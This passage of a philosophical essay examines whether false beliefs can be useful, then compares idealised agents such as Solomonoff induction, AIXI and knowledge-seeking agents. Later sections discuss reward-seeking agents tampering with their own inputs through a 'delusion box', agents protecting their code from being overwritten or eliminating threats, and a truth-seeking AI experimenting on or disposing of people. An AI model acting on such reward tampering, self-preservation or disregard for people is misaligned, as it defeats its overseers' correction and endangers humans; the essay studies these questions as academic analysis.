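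Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, in which the agent updates properly but can't tell exactly what she has learned. Suppose she can glance at an unmarked dial whose single hand may point in any of 60 directions. A glance reveals the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, her evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she should think an even number twice as likely as an odd one, although the number is odd. If the hand is at an even number, her evidence similarly favours odd. Suppose also that bets on odd and even each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Without looking, she values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. If she looks, she will value the losing bet at about 67 cents and buy it. If she knows all this in advance, she should refuse to look, even though looking is free.

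This argument assumes that she can't tell which evidence she has. If she could tell that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53. Many philosophers think that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle this, only that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on a disputed claim about inexact perception.

### When other people react to what one knows

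Good's theorem assumes that gathering information doesn't change which acts are available to the agent or what results they have. Other people can change either once they learn what she knows. The standard source for this point is Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), and later economists often explain it using insurance as an example.

Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while her neighbour's land does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks she has, so a sack matters more to someone who has few. If they agree in advance to share the harvest, each is sure of 50 sacks, for a utility of about 7.1. But if a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the farmer who will have a harvest has no reason to share it. So before the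 announcement, each faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A guaranteed 25 sacks would also have a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as many as 25 of her 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet.

If only one farmer heard the forecast and nobody knew she had, she would gain by offering to share only when her own land was about to fail. Her expected utility would be about 8.5. But if her neighbour knew she had heard it, he would infer from her offer that her harvest was going to fail, and he would refuse.

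In Hirshleifer's example, people trade claims to future corn, and all own the same amounts. If one of them privately learns which of two futures will occur, her expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, prices change but nobody's consumption does, and expected utility stays at 9.54. He concludes that people who own different things and dislike risk would pay an outsider not to reveal the future before trading begins. Revealing it does not cause this harm if they have already traded. The harm also has to be weighed against any benefit from acting on the news, for example by investing in whatever will be productive.

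Later economists have found conditions under which the harm prevails. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, proves that better information makes everyone worse off in competitive markets where people share risks, if total demand matches that of an imaginary person who owns all the wealth. In the model in *The Two Faces of Information*, public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but weakens the insurance they get from trading with each other.

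None of this makes inaccurate beliefs useful. The farmers do well when both have a credence of 0.5 that the year will be wet, which is what their evidence supports. They do worse when both come closer to the truth, because they lose an agreement that depended on neither knowing whether the year would be wet.

Information can also leave even a lone decision-maker worse off when someone else has predicted her choice. In one of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes an agent would take if she had no information, and has put a dollar in that box. A bystander offers the agent a note that correctly names the box with the dollar 90 per cent of the time. If she ignores the note she is sure to get the dollar, but if she reads it she will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

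Skyrms gives a related case in which the answer depends on which decision theory one uses. In Newcomb's problem, someone can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a visible thousand dollars. A good predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if the prediction was that the chooser would take it alone. Under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it, the chooser should take only the opaque box and refuse a free look inside it. If she looked, she would then take both whatever she saw, so agreeing to look is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

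### Beliefs that change their own outcome

A belief can also affect whether it comes true. Suppose the forager has to jump a stream, and confidence helps her to jump well. If her credence that she will clear it is p, her chance of doing so is 0.3 + 0.5p. Only a credence of 0.6 matches the chance it produces. If she is certain she will clear the stream, she is overconfident, but her chance rises to 0.8.

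Surprisingly, she also gets a better score for accuracy. Her expected Brier penalty is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

This falls steadily as p rises. It is 0.24 when her credence is 0.6 and 0.20 when she is certain. A proper scoring rule's guarantee holds only if her credence does not influence the event, so here an agent who cared only about her score would also try to make herself certain.

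She would find it hard to stay certain if she understood how her confidence affects her chance of making the jump. Starting from certainty, she would calculate that her chance was 0.8, then that a credence of 0.8 gave her a chance of 0.7, and so on towards 0.6. The false belief is also dangerous if she doesn't have to jump. If falling would be nine times as bad as crossing would be good, jumping is a bad idea even with a chance of 0.8, but she will jump because she is certain she will make it.

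### Errors with unequal costs

Many supposedly useful false beliefs don't affect their own truth. They concern situations in which one kind of error costs much more than the other. Suppose the forager hears a rustle that may be a predator. Staying when there is a predator costs 99, and fleeing when there is none costs 1. If her credence in a predator is p, staying costs 99p on average and fleeing costs 1 − p, so she should flee whenever p is above 0.01. (The threshold for all-or-nothing belief came from the same kind of sum.)

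If five rustles in a hundred come from predators, fleeing every time leads to a total loss of 95, and staying every time leads to a loss of 495. She should therefore flee every time, although 95 of her flights will be needless. Her beliefs can still be accurate, with a credence of exactly 0.05 that each rustle is a predator, even though someone watching might conclude that she imagines predators everywhere.

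Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton, David Buss and Daniel Nettle developed, applies this reasoning to evolution. Natural selection should favour biases that avoid the more harmful error, even if they increase the total number of errors. *The Evolution of Cognitive Bias*, by Haselton, Nettle and Andrews, includes such biases as one of three categories in an evolutionary framework. The other two are shortcuts that usually work and apparent biases that arise because experimenters set people unnatural tasks.

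Error management theory may not concern false beliefs at all. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, note its claim that cognitive biases may be design features rather than flaws, but complain that existing accounts are vague about what a bias is. If only behaviour is biased, the theory adds little to the advice to maximise expected utility. It adds more only if something prevents animals from forming accurate credences and then weighing the consequences of possible errors, so that selection has to build caution into the beliefs themselves.

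Suppose an animal always flees when its credence in a predator passes one half, and selection can't change this rule but can change how the animal forms its credence. If the animal multiplies the odds of a predator by 99, a true probability of 0.01 becomes a credence of 0.5, so it flees whenever the true probability passes 0.01, which is when it should. It then does as well as the forager, but no better.

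The biased animal will do worse if it uses the same credence for a different decision. Suppose setting a trap uses 1 unit of utility and returns 10 if a predator is about. If the probability of a predator is 0.05, the expected return is 0.5, so the trap is not worth setting. The biased animal has a credence of about 0.84, so it sets the trap and loses 0.5 on average. False belief is therefore better in such cases only if keeping credence and utility separate reduces utility by more than the mistakes that come from combining them.

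In 2009 the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed the candidates for adaptive misbelief, or false belief that selection favoured because it was useful. They thought that cases like the rustle might involve only cautious action. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) reports that McKay and Dennett found a single compelling candidate, positive illusions, which are inflated views of one's own qualities, control over events and safety from harm.

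### Overconfidence in contests

Johnson and Fowler model how such illusions could evolve. Two individuals want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger takes the resource. Each overestimates or underestimates the other's strength by ε, with equal probability. An individual claims the resource if she thinks she is the stronger, and she may think so partly because she overrates herself. When r/c is above 3/2, the only stable population is one in which everyone overrates her own strength by exactly ε.

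One can see where 3/2 comes from by taking a member of this population who, without her bias, would judge herself slightly weaker than her rival. There are four combinations of errors, which Johnson and Fowler treat as equally likely. In two of them she really is weaker, her rival makes a claim, and claiming costs her c. In another she is stronger but her rival makes a claim anyway, so she fights and ends up with r − c. In the last she is stronger, her rival overestimates her and stays away, and she gets r for nothing. Her average payoff from claiming is

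(−c − c + (r − c) + r)/4 = r/2 − 3c/4

This is positive when r/c is above 3/2. She should therefore claim the resource even though it looks as if she would lose. (The supplement to the paper gives r/4 − 3c/4 for this case, which would put the threshold at 3 and looks like a slip.)

When r/c is between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and so is an unbiased population if errors of perception are small enough. Below 1/3, a population of underconfident individuals is stable. Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the errors varied continuously. In these, overconfidence took over once r/c exceeded about 0.7, and an unbiased population was stable only at one exact ratio. When conflict harmed winners a fifth as much as losers, the threshold for overconfidence fell to about 0.45.

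But the calculation that produced 3/2 involved no false beliefs. An individual who judged her own strength correctly and worked out the average payoff would claim the resource in the same cases. Johnson and Fowler accept that overconfidence makes individuals behave as if they had done this calculation, and suggest that selection favoured overconfidence because it was simpler. Unbiased individuals lose in the model because they, like overconfident ones, must claim only when they think they are stronger, which is a bad rule when the prize is large. The model therefore shows that a false belief can compensate for a bad rule, as it did for the animal that fled only at one half, but not that a false belief is better than an accurate belief with a good rule.

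Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues make a similar criticism of this research in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*. They distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are suboptimal. They argue that explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict, or on deceiving oneself to deceive others, still lack crucial elements.

Self-deception, more plausibly than overconfidence, does something that accurate belief can't. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people hide the truth from themselves to hide it better from others. If rivals can read the forager's doubts in her face, a good rule won't help her, because they will act on those doubts before she acts. A forager with accurate beliefs could match a self-deceived one only if she could deceive them equally well. She is in the same position as the farmer whose neighbour knew she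 had heard the forecast.

Johnson and Fowler leave this possibility out of their model, in which nobody can observe anyone else's confidence. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, model bluffing as well as overconfidence and let both spread through a network. In their account, bluffing brings a clear but risky advantage, while overconfidence can harm the individual who has it. They also find that individuals with high real capability can sustain both.

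### Misperception that helps a group

False beliefs might benefit a group even if they harm the individuals who hold them. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated 500 agents, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with three neighbours. In this game, everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do, but each agent does best by accepting help without returning it. The agents could not see the real payoffs. Each inherited beliefs about the payoffs, learned how often its neighbours cooperated, and did what was rational given those beliefs. The real payoffs determined whose offspring replaced the agents that died.

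The results depended on how much cooperation was worth. When the benefit of receiving help was about 4.3 times the cost of giving it, most agents evolved to see the game as one in which cooperating was the only rational choice, and none saw it correctly. When the benefit was only about 2.1 times the cost, most agents evolved a roughly correct view of the game and cooperated much less. An agent in the higher-benefit world that suddenly saw the real payoffs could have exploited its neighbours for a short-term gain.

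These perceptions could be beliefs, but Kaznatcheev and colleagues say that they could also represent emotional biases such as a dislike of inequality. An agent that knew the real payoffs but enjoyed helping its neighbours would behave in the same way. Its utility would differ from its fitness, but it would have no false beliefs. The simulation therefore shows that agents who act as if the payoffs were different can do well together, but not whether they act this way because of false beliefs or unselfish desires.

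*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes another way a biased individual can help others. Suppose people choose in turn between two pools, one of which is clean. Each has a private hint about which it is, and sees what earlier people chose. If the second person's hint conflicts with the first person's choice, the evidence is equally strong on both sides, and she might as well toss a coin. If she ends up copying the first person, the third sees two matching choices and copies them, although the hints behind them conflicted. A slightly overconfident second person would follow her own hint instead, so her choice would reveal it. If hints are right 70 per cent of the time, this raises the third person's chance of choosing the clean pool from about 74 to 78 per cent.

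Overconfidence does not harm the second person in this example, because she is right 70 per cent of the time either way. But here too the benefit comes from what she does. If everyone agreed to follow their own hints in a tie, the third person would gain just as much and nobody would need to be overconfident.

### The evidence for positive illusions

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that mentally healthy people tend to have positive illusions and are better off for them. Much of the evidence for these illusions came from surveys in which most people rated themselves above average. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in 2011 that such ratings can be rational. Suppose that half of all drivers are safe, with a 10 per cent chance of an accident in a year, and half are risky, with a 50 per cent chance. In a group of 100, we can expect 45 safe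 and 25 risky drivers to have no accident in the first year. Each of these 70 should be about 64 per cent confident (45/70) that she is a safe driver. So 70 per cent of drivers would reasonably think they are probably in the safer half, and their confidence would be accurate on average.

People also tend to rate themselves below average at difficult skills such as juggling. A general habit of self-flattery would not produce this pattern.

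The evidence that illusions are beneficial is also mixed. In 2019, Sarah Humberg and colleagues compared six hypotheses about self-perception and psychological adjustment, using data from nearly 3,000 people and objective tests of reasoning and vocabulary. A high opinion of one's own ability best predicted most measures of adjustment, whether or not the ability matched it. They found some specific effects of overestimating oneself, but little support for the idea that either accuracy or slight overestimation is best. These correlations can't show whether a high opinion of oneself makes people well adjusted or the reverse. In 2022, Amelia Dev and colleagues failed to replicate the related classic finding that depressed people see their own control over events more accurately.

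None of these studies measured survival or reproduction. Thinking well of oneself seems to go with feeling well, but nobody has shown that overestimating oneself is beneficial, let alone that natural selection favoured it for that reason. So the best candidate for an adaptive misbelief is weaker than it looked in 2009.

### Whether everyone has reason to value truth

Stich argues that most of us have no good reason to value truth, either for itself or as a means. His argument does not depend on evidence about illusions. To argue against valuing truth as a means, he needs only cases in which a false belief would have served someone better. In one of his examples, a man correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7.45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had thought it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived. Stich concludes that we should judge ways of thinking by how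 well they bring about the things we value, which need not include truth.

The example shows little by itself. The man had no evidence that the plane would crash, and a habit of getting departure times wrong would have made him miss many safe flights. Good's theorem is consistent with such bad luck, since it concerns what an agent can expect from evidence before seeing it. The harder cases give Stich more support, because someone could have known in advance that the farmers would be better off without an accurate forecast and that the forager would jump better if she was overconfident.

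The philosopher Hilary Kornblith replied to Stich in 1993. He accepts that we should judge ways of thinking by how well they serve what we value, but argues that to do this we have to work out what each one would lead to and compare the results. If our beliefs about the consequences are false, we are likely to choose badly by our own standards. Anyone with goals therefore has reason to want ways of thinking that lead to true beliefs. Kornblith concludes that norms of belief apply to everyone, even though they depend on the believer's desires.

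The argument holds even where a false belief is useful. The forager needs true beliefs about how confidence affects her jumping and how much a fall would harm her in order to know that overconfidence would help her at the stream. If she makes herself overconfident everywhere, she will also jump when she should walk round. A 2014 forum post, *The Truth and Instrumental Rationality*, adds that self-deception can hide the harm it does. In its parable, a man leads five people across a river by treading on what looks like a stone but is someone's head. To stay calm, he convinces himself that it is a stone. He then treads on more heads without noticing, and twenty people drown. Several readers objected that the story was contrived, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. But a person who has deceived herself is poorly placed to discover that the deception was a mistake.

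Kornblith's argument gives everyone a reason to value truth, but only as a means to their goals, and only for some truths. To choose between actions, a person needs true beliefs about what each would lead to, and her goals determine which facts are relevant.

The argument also applies only to agents who work out the consequences of their options. Some moths drop to the ground when they hear a bat's call. They don't need true beliefs about bats to compare their options, because selection has already removed moths that reacted differently. Kornblith could reply that the response still has to track something real, since dropping at random would not save the moth. That seems right, but the moth only has to distinguish probable bat calls from other sounds, which requires far less than an accurate picture of what is flying above it.

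## Ideal agents that seek knowledge and ideal agents that seek reward

A moth can survive while knowing very little about the world because it has few decisions to make. At the other extreme, theorists have defined agents with unlimited memory and computing time that must cope with any world a computer could simulate. Nobody can build these agents, but their definitions are exact, so one can work out what an ideal intelligence would do if its final objective were truth and compare it with one with a different objective.

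### Solomonoff induction

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in the 1960s. It receives a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and gives a credence for each possible next digit. The string might record whether a pool was clean (0) or foul (1) on successive mornings. The predictor's hypotheses are computer programs. It considers every program that could run on one general-purpose computer, the reference machine, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the total weight behind a string x is

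M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The credence that the next digit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

Suppose the pool's record so far is 010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs produce it. A 10-bit program alternates forever, while a 13-bit program alternates for six digits and then prints only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the predictor's credence that the next digit is 0 is 8/9. If the next digit is 0, the predictor discards the longer program. This is Bayes' rule with starting credences that depend on program length.

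Favouring short programs is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates it with a standard test question, which asks for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that Solomonoff's method also deals with older puzzles about evidence, such as why seeing a green apple should do so little to confirm that all ravens are black.

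If the shortest program for the actual sequence is k bits long, a predictor using this method that always bets on the likelier digit will be wrong at most about k times, however long the sequence runs. The programs start with a total weight of at most 1. When the predictor is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong digit, so each mistake removes at least half of the total. The total can't fall below the weight of the true program, which is 2^(−k), so it can halve at most k times. If the pool alternates for ever, the predictor will make at most ten mistakes about it.

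The guarantee assumes that some program generates the sequence. A computer can approximate M from below but cannot calculate it exactly. If two programs always give the same output, no evidence can distinguish them, even if one better describes the process that produces the data.

### From prediction to reward

Solomonoff's predictor makes predictions but does not act. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with a rule for choosing actions and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit its history and weights the rest by length, giving shorter programs more weight. It then considers every possible course of action and every way the world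 might respond, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to measure intelligence. An agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V, summed over every computable environment

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low, because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. A crude agent that kept a table of which actions had paid off would beat it.

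The measure scores agents on the quality of their bets rather than on luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will say yes without hesitation, and the man will then shoot her. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. The intelligent player still reasoned well, as Stich's airline passenger did, despite the bad outcome.

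This scheme doesn't reward understanding the world for its own sake. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with a rich, complicated structure in which the reward is always at its maximum, so an agent that does nothing gets the highest possible score. They also point out that a false hypothesis can be optimal if the parts of the world it gets wrong don't affect reward. Across many environments, good predictors will usually collect more reward, so they still score higher on the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accordingly treats the measure as one of performance in decision making. Efficiency doesn't count either. Legg and Hutter say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

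An agent that wants truth only as a means may never discover much of it. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, AIXI's estimate of how much reward its behaviour will bring becomes accurate in the long run, but its beliefs about actions it never takes may not. In some environments it eventually decides that its current behaviour is good enough and that further exploration would probably lose more reward than it gained, so it misses a better option for ever. The agent is acting reasonably given its beliefs, since Good's theorem gives it a reason to gather information only when doing so sacrifices no reward.

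### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine it is written for, but this has a limited effect on prediction. If a translator of c bits lets one machine run another machine's programs, switching machines adds at most c bits to the shortest program for any sequence, and so adds about c to the limit on mistakes. The abstract of Hutter's original paper, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), calls AIXI a "parameterless theory", which suggests that the choice of machine would hardly matter for action either. But in 2007 Legg and Hutter conceded that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

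Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such limit exists for AIXI. They choose any policy that a computer can follow, such as sitting still, and build a machine on which AIXI becomes dogmatic about it. On this machine, one hypothesis has an enormous starting weight. It says that the world behaves normally for as long as the agent sits still, but that any movement will bring a reward of zero for ever. Suppose that this hypothesis begins with ten times the weight of all the ordinary ones together. If the agent moves, its expected reward is at most

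(10/11) × 0 + (1/11) × 1 ≈ 0.09

So if the agent expects a reward above 0.1 from sitting still, it will sit still and never find out that the threat is empty. A passive predictor's bad hypotheses lose weight whenever they lead to mistakes, but this hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary ones until the agent moves.

The same trick can make AIXI bad at prediction. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and that it is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third digit right. It will keep to that policy and earn an average of 1/3, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. (If it cared only about the next reward, the threat would not work.)

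Rankings of agents also depend on the choice of machine. If an AIXI is built on one machine, another machine can give a weight of 0.99 to a world in which the AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum. Measured on the second machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also show that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can get as close as one likes to the top score if the machine is chosen to suit it. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

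Agents can be ranked without weighting the environments if one does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. This comparison can rank agents by accuracy, though it seldom applies, but it can never rank them by reward over all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other forever after their actions first differ, and another environment does the reverse.

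Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that the dogmatic machine is contrived, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried to do so by considering how easily machines can imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. A dogmatic machine can also need only a short translator. The version that makes an agent follow a given policy whenever the agent expects more than 0.01 reward from it needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

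Sensible machines may still give reasonable rankings, and Legg and Hutter found that natural choices of machine made little difference for the simple agents they compared. But a ranking by reward depends on a prior about which worlds are likely, so it is not a context-free standard. Prediction comes closer to one, because enough evidence will correct a bad prior. The amount of evidence needed still depends on the machine, and for some machines it is more than an agent will see in its lifetime.

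### Four agents and a delusion box

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau defined an agent that he placed halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. It plans as AIXI does, but its goal is to explore its world completely, so it literally seeks truth and needs no teacher to give it rewards.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares this agent with three others that use the same planning rule. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses and alters the incoming signals however the agent programs it to. The box stands for all the ways a capable agent might tamper with its own inputs.

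| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal it receives | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations, preferably soon | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that it can predict |
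| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses about the world that it can rule out, weighted by credence | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeker can prefer trying to use the box without being certain that it exists. Let P be its credence that the box exists, and suppose that honest work earns an average reward of 0.5. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P), generously assuming that honest work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. Trying to use the box is therefore worth more once P is above 2/3.

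The prediction-seeker matters most for the claim that intelligence is about truth. It has the same aim as Solomonoff's predictor, but it can also act, and it uses this ability to blind itself. Its predictions are then perfect, but it learns nothing about the world. A proper scoring rule gives an agent no reason to misreport its credences, but an agent that can choose its questions can still raise its score by choosing easy ones. An agent that maximises accuracy will therefore behave differently from one that tries to find things out once they can affect what they observe.

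The knowledge-seeker instead looks for observations it can't predict, because those rule out the most hypotheses. The output of a program it wrote itself can show that there is a box, but not what lies beyond it, so the agent has to let real observations in.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and that the pair label them "statements" and "arguments". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the argument about the knowledge-seeker depends on what the box can do. If the box could produce truly random observations, it might keep this agent occupied too.

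Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the environment, so the environment can overwrite it. For comparison, they add a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. All four original agents now have reasons to protect their code, but these reasons differ. The reward-seeker already gets the maximum reward from the box, so its only remaining concern is losing the code that operates the box. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the ideal reward-seeker behaves exactly like the survival agent. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe, perhaps by hiding or eliminating threats, and then use the box. The prediction-seeker faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because to watch for danger it has to let in observations that it may fail to predict.

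The knowledge-seeker protects its code because a damaged agent can't choose informative actions. Unlike the survival agent, it also has to keep learning. If the environment deletes the survival agent's code for one step after it tries a certain action, the agent may never try that action again, even if the action later becomes safe. The knowledge-seeker therefore treats survival as a means to knowledge, while the reward-seeker with a delusion box pursues survival as if it were the only goal. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine.

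### Information and noise

The early knowledge-seekers were flawed because they treated improbable observations as informative. This is right in a world without chance, where an agent that can't predict what it will see must be unsure how the world works, and will learn something from seeing the result. In a world with chance, an observation can also be improbable because it is noise. *AIXIjs* gives the example of a detuned television, which such an agent would watch for ever because every pattern of static is extremely unlikely.

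A small example shows the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an agent can either roll a fair eight-sided die or test whether a spring feeds a pool. It thinks the probability that a spring feeds the pool is 0.5, and the test is right 80 per cent of the time. A common measure of surprise, in bits, is −log₂ of the outcome's probability. Each result of the die has a probability of 1/8, so a roll brings 3 bits of surprise, while each result of the test has a probability of 1/2 and brings 1 bit. An agent that seeks surprise will therefore keep rolling the die.

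The remedy is to measure the change in the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average surprise one should expect from learning the answer. Before the test, the agent's credences about the spring are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit. After either result, one credence is 0.8 and the other is 0.2, and the entropy is about 0.72 bits. So the test gives the agent about 0.28 bits of information. A roll of the die gives none, because the agent already knows that the die is fair.

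In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter built an agent on this measure. They proved that it doesn't count noise as information and that it avoids traps it could never escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a knowledge-seeker has this advantage because it doesn't have to balance exploring against earning reward. The agent should also have no incentive to use a delusion box full of random static, because the static, like the die, gives it no information.

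Even this agent can't settle some hypotheses. *AIXIjs* mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which nobody can refute before Wednesday. The agent also ignores many truths. It may be as true that the die landed on 5 this morning as that any law of physics holds, but the agent gains nothing by learning it, because the result has no bearing on its hypotheses about how the world works. This seems to help with the problem of trivial truths, though the agent makes the distinction only because its designers gave it hypotheses about laws and chances. Whether it would read a telephone directory depends on whether its hypotheses treat the numbers as fixed features of the world or as the results of chance. *AIXIjs* calls knowledge an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", and that choice again depends on someone's view of which questions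 matter.

### Whether intelligence determines goals

The same planning rule works whether an agent's utility comes from reward, goals, predictions or knowledge. In the software for *AIXIjs*, the knowledge-seekers are copies of a reward-seeking agent with a different utility function, and some of the agents differ by a single line of code. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the general version of this idea, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. If this is right, an ideal intelligence could seek truth but need not do so.

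Bostrom allows some exceptions: a very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Comparing the formal agents suggests another qualification, that an agent's goal can affect how much it knows even if the planning rule is the same. The knowledge-seeker ends up with true beliefs that AIXI never acquires.

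A philosopher might object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is worth pursuing and be moved to pursue it, so if truth is valuable in itself, such a mind would come to want it. David Hume's view that belief alone never motivates anyone would block this objection, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He replies that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override any belief about what is worth pursuing. It might also be highly intelligent without ever forming such a belief, or its design might be so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires.

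These replies work because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be extremely intelligent. Someone who thinks an ideal mind must also be rational in Parfit's sense can accept everything Bostrom says about planners and still deny that an ideal mind could want just anything. She would then have to show that reason requires a mind to value truth for its own sake, and the arguments so far show only that most goals make some truths useful. Bostrom's narrower notion seems the right one for predicting what a powerful machine would do, because a machine that plans well will get results whether or not its aims are rational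 in Parfit's sense.

### Whether a truth-seeking AI would preserve humanity

In the spring of 2023 Elon Musk announced that he would build "TruthGPT", and then spoke of a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Bailey and Schneider, in *Nautilus*, took him to mean a chatbot that dispenses truth. They objected that such systems inherit the biases of their training data and can't show how they reach their answers, so users would have no justification for trusting them. Their objection is about whether a machine's statements meet a standard of truth, but Musk's larger claim is about its goals. He argues that an AI that cares about truth and curiosity would keep humanity in existence because people are interesting.

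Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer this in an online supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It could get far more symmetry by rearranging people's atoms than by keeping people around for their roughly symmetrical bodies and the wheels they make. Even if it had a taste for specifically human symmetry, it could breed more symmetrical people and store them using few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs did something similar to chickens. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same holds for truth on any concrete measure of it. Happy and free people would not be the most efficient source of truths, and the people alive today would be even less likely to be.

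The agent that Orseau and colleagues defined gives us a concrete way to test Musk's claim, which is strongest while the agent still knows little about people. If it destroyed them before studying them, it would lose information it could never recover, so it has a reason to wait. But it gains from watching people only while its predictions about them are improving. Once it understands them as well as it can, any behaviour it still can't predict is worth no more to it than a roll of the die. In the meantime, it has no reason to prefer harmless experiments, since starving a town, for example, would teach it things it couldn't learn by observing a well-fed one.

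A defender of Musk could say that free people keep producing new ideas, and that captive or dead people would not. That may be true, but the defence works only if people are also more informative than anything else the AI could make with the same land and energy, such as telescopes or particle accelerators, and nobody has given a reason to expect this.

Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is also limited, because it assumes that the AI is powerful enough to rearrange the world and that its desire for truth is never satisfied. They accept that an AI with other preferences could treat people well, provided that some of those preferences were about people. So a system that valued both truth and human welfare might be safe, but only its concern for welfare would protect us. Ring and Orseau's recommendation of knowledge-seeking agents faces the same difficulty. Their agent doesn't deceive itself, but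 that wouldn't protect people if it could learn more by experimenting on them.

### An AI that explains without acting

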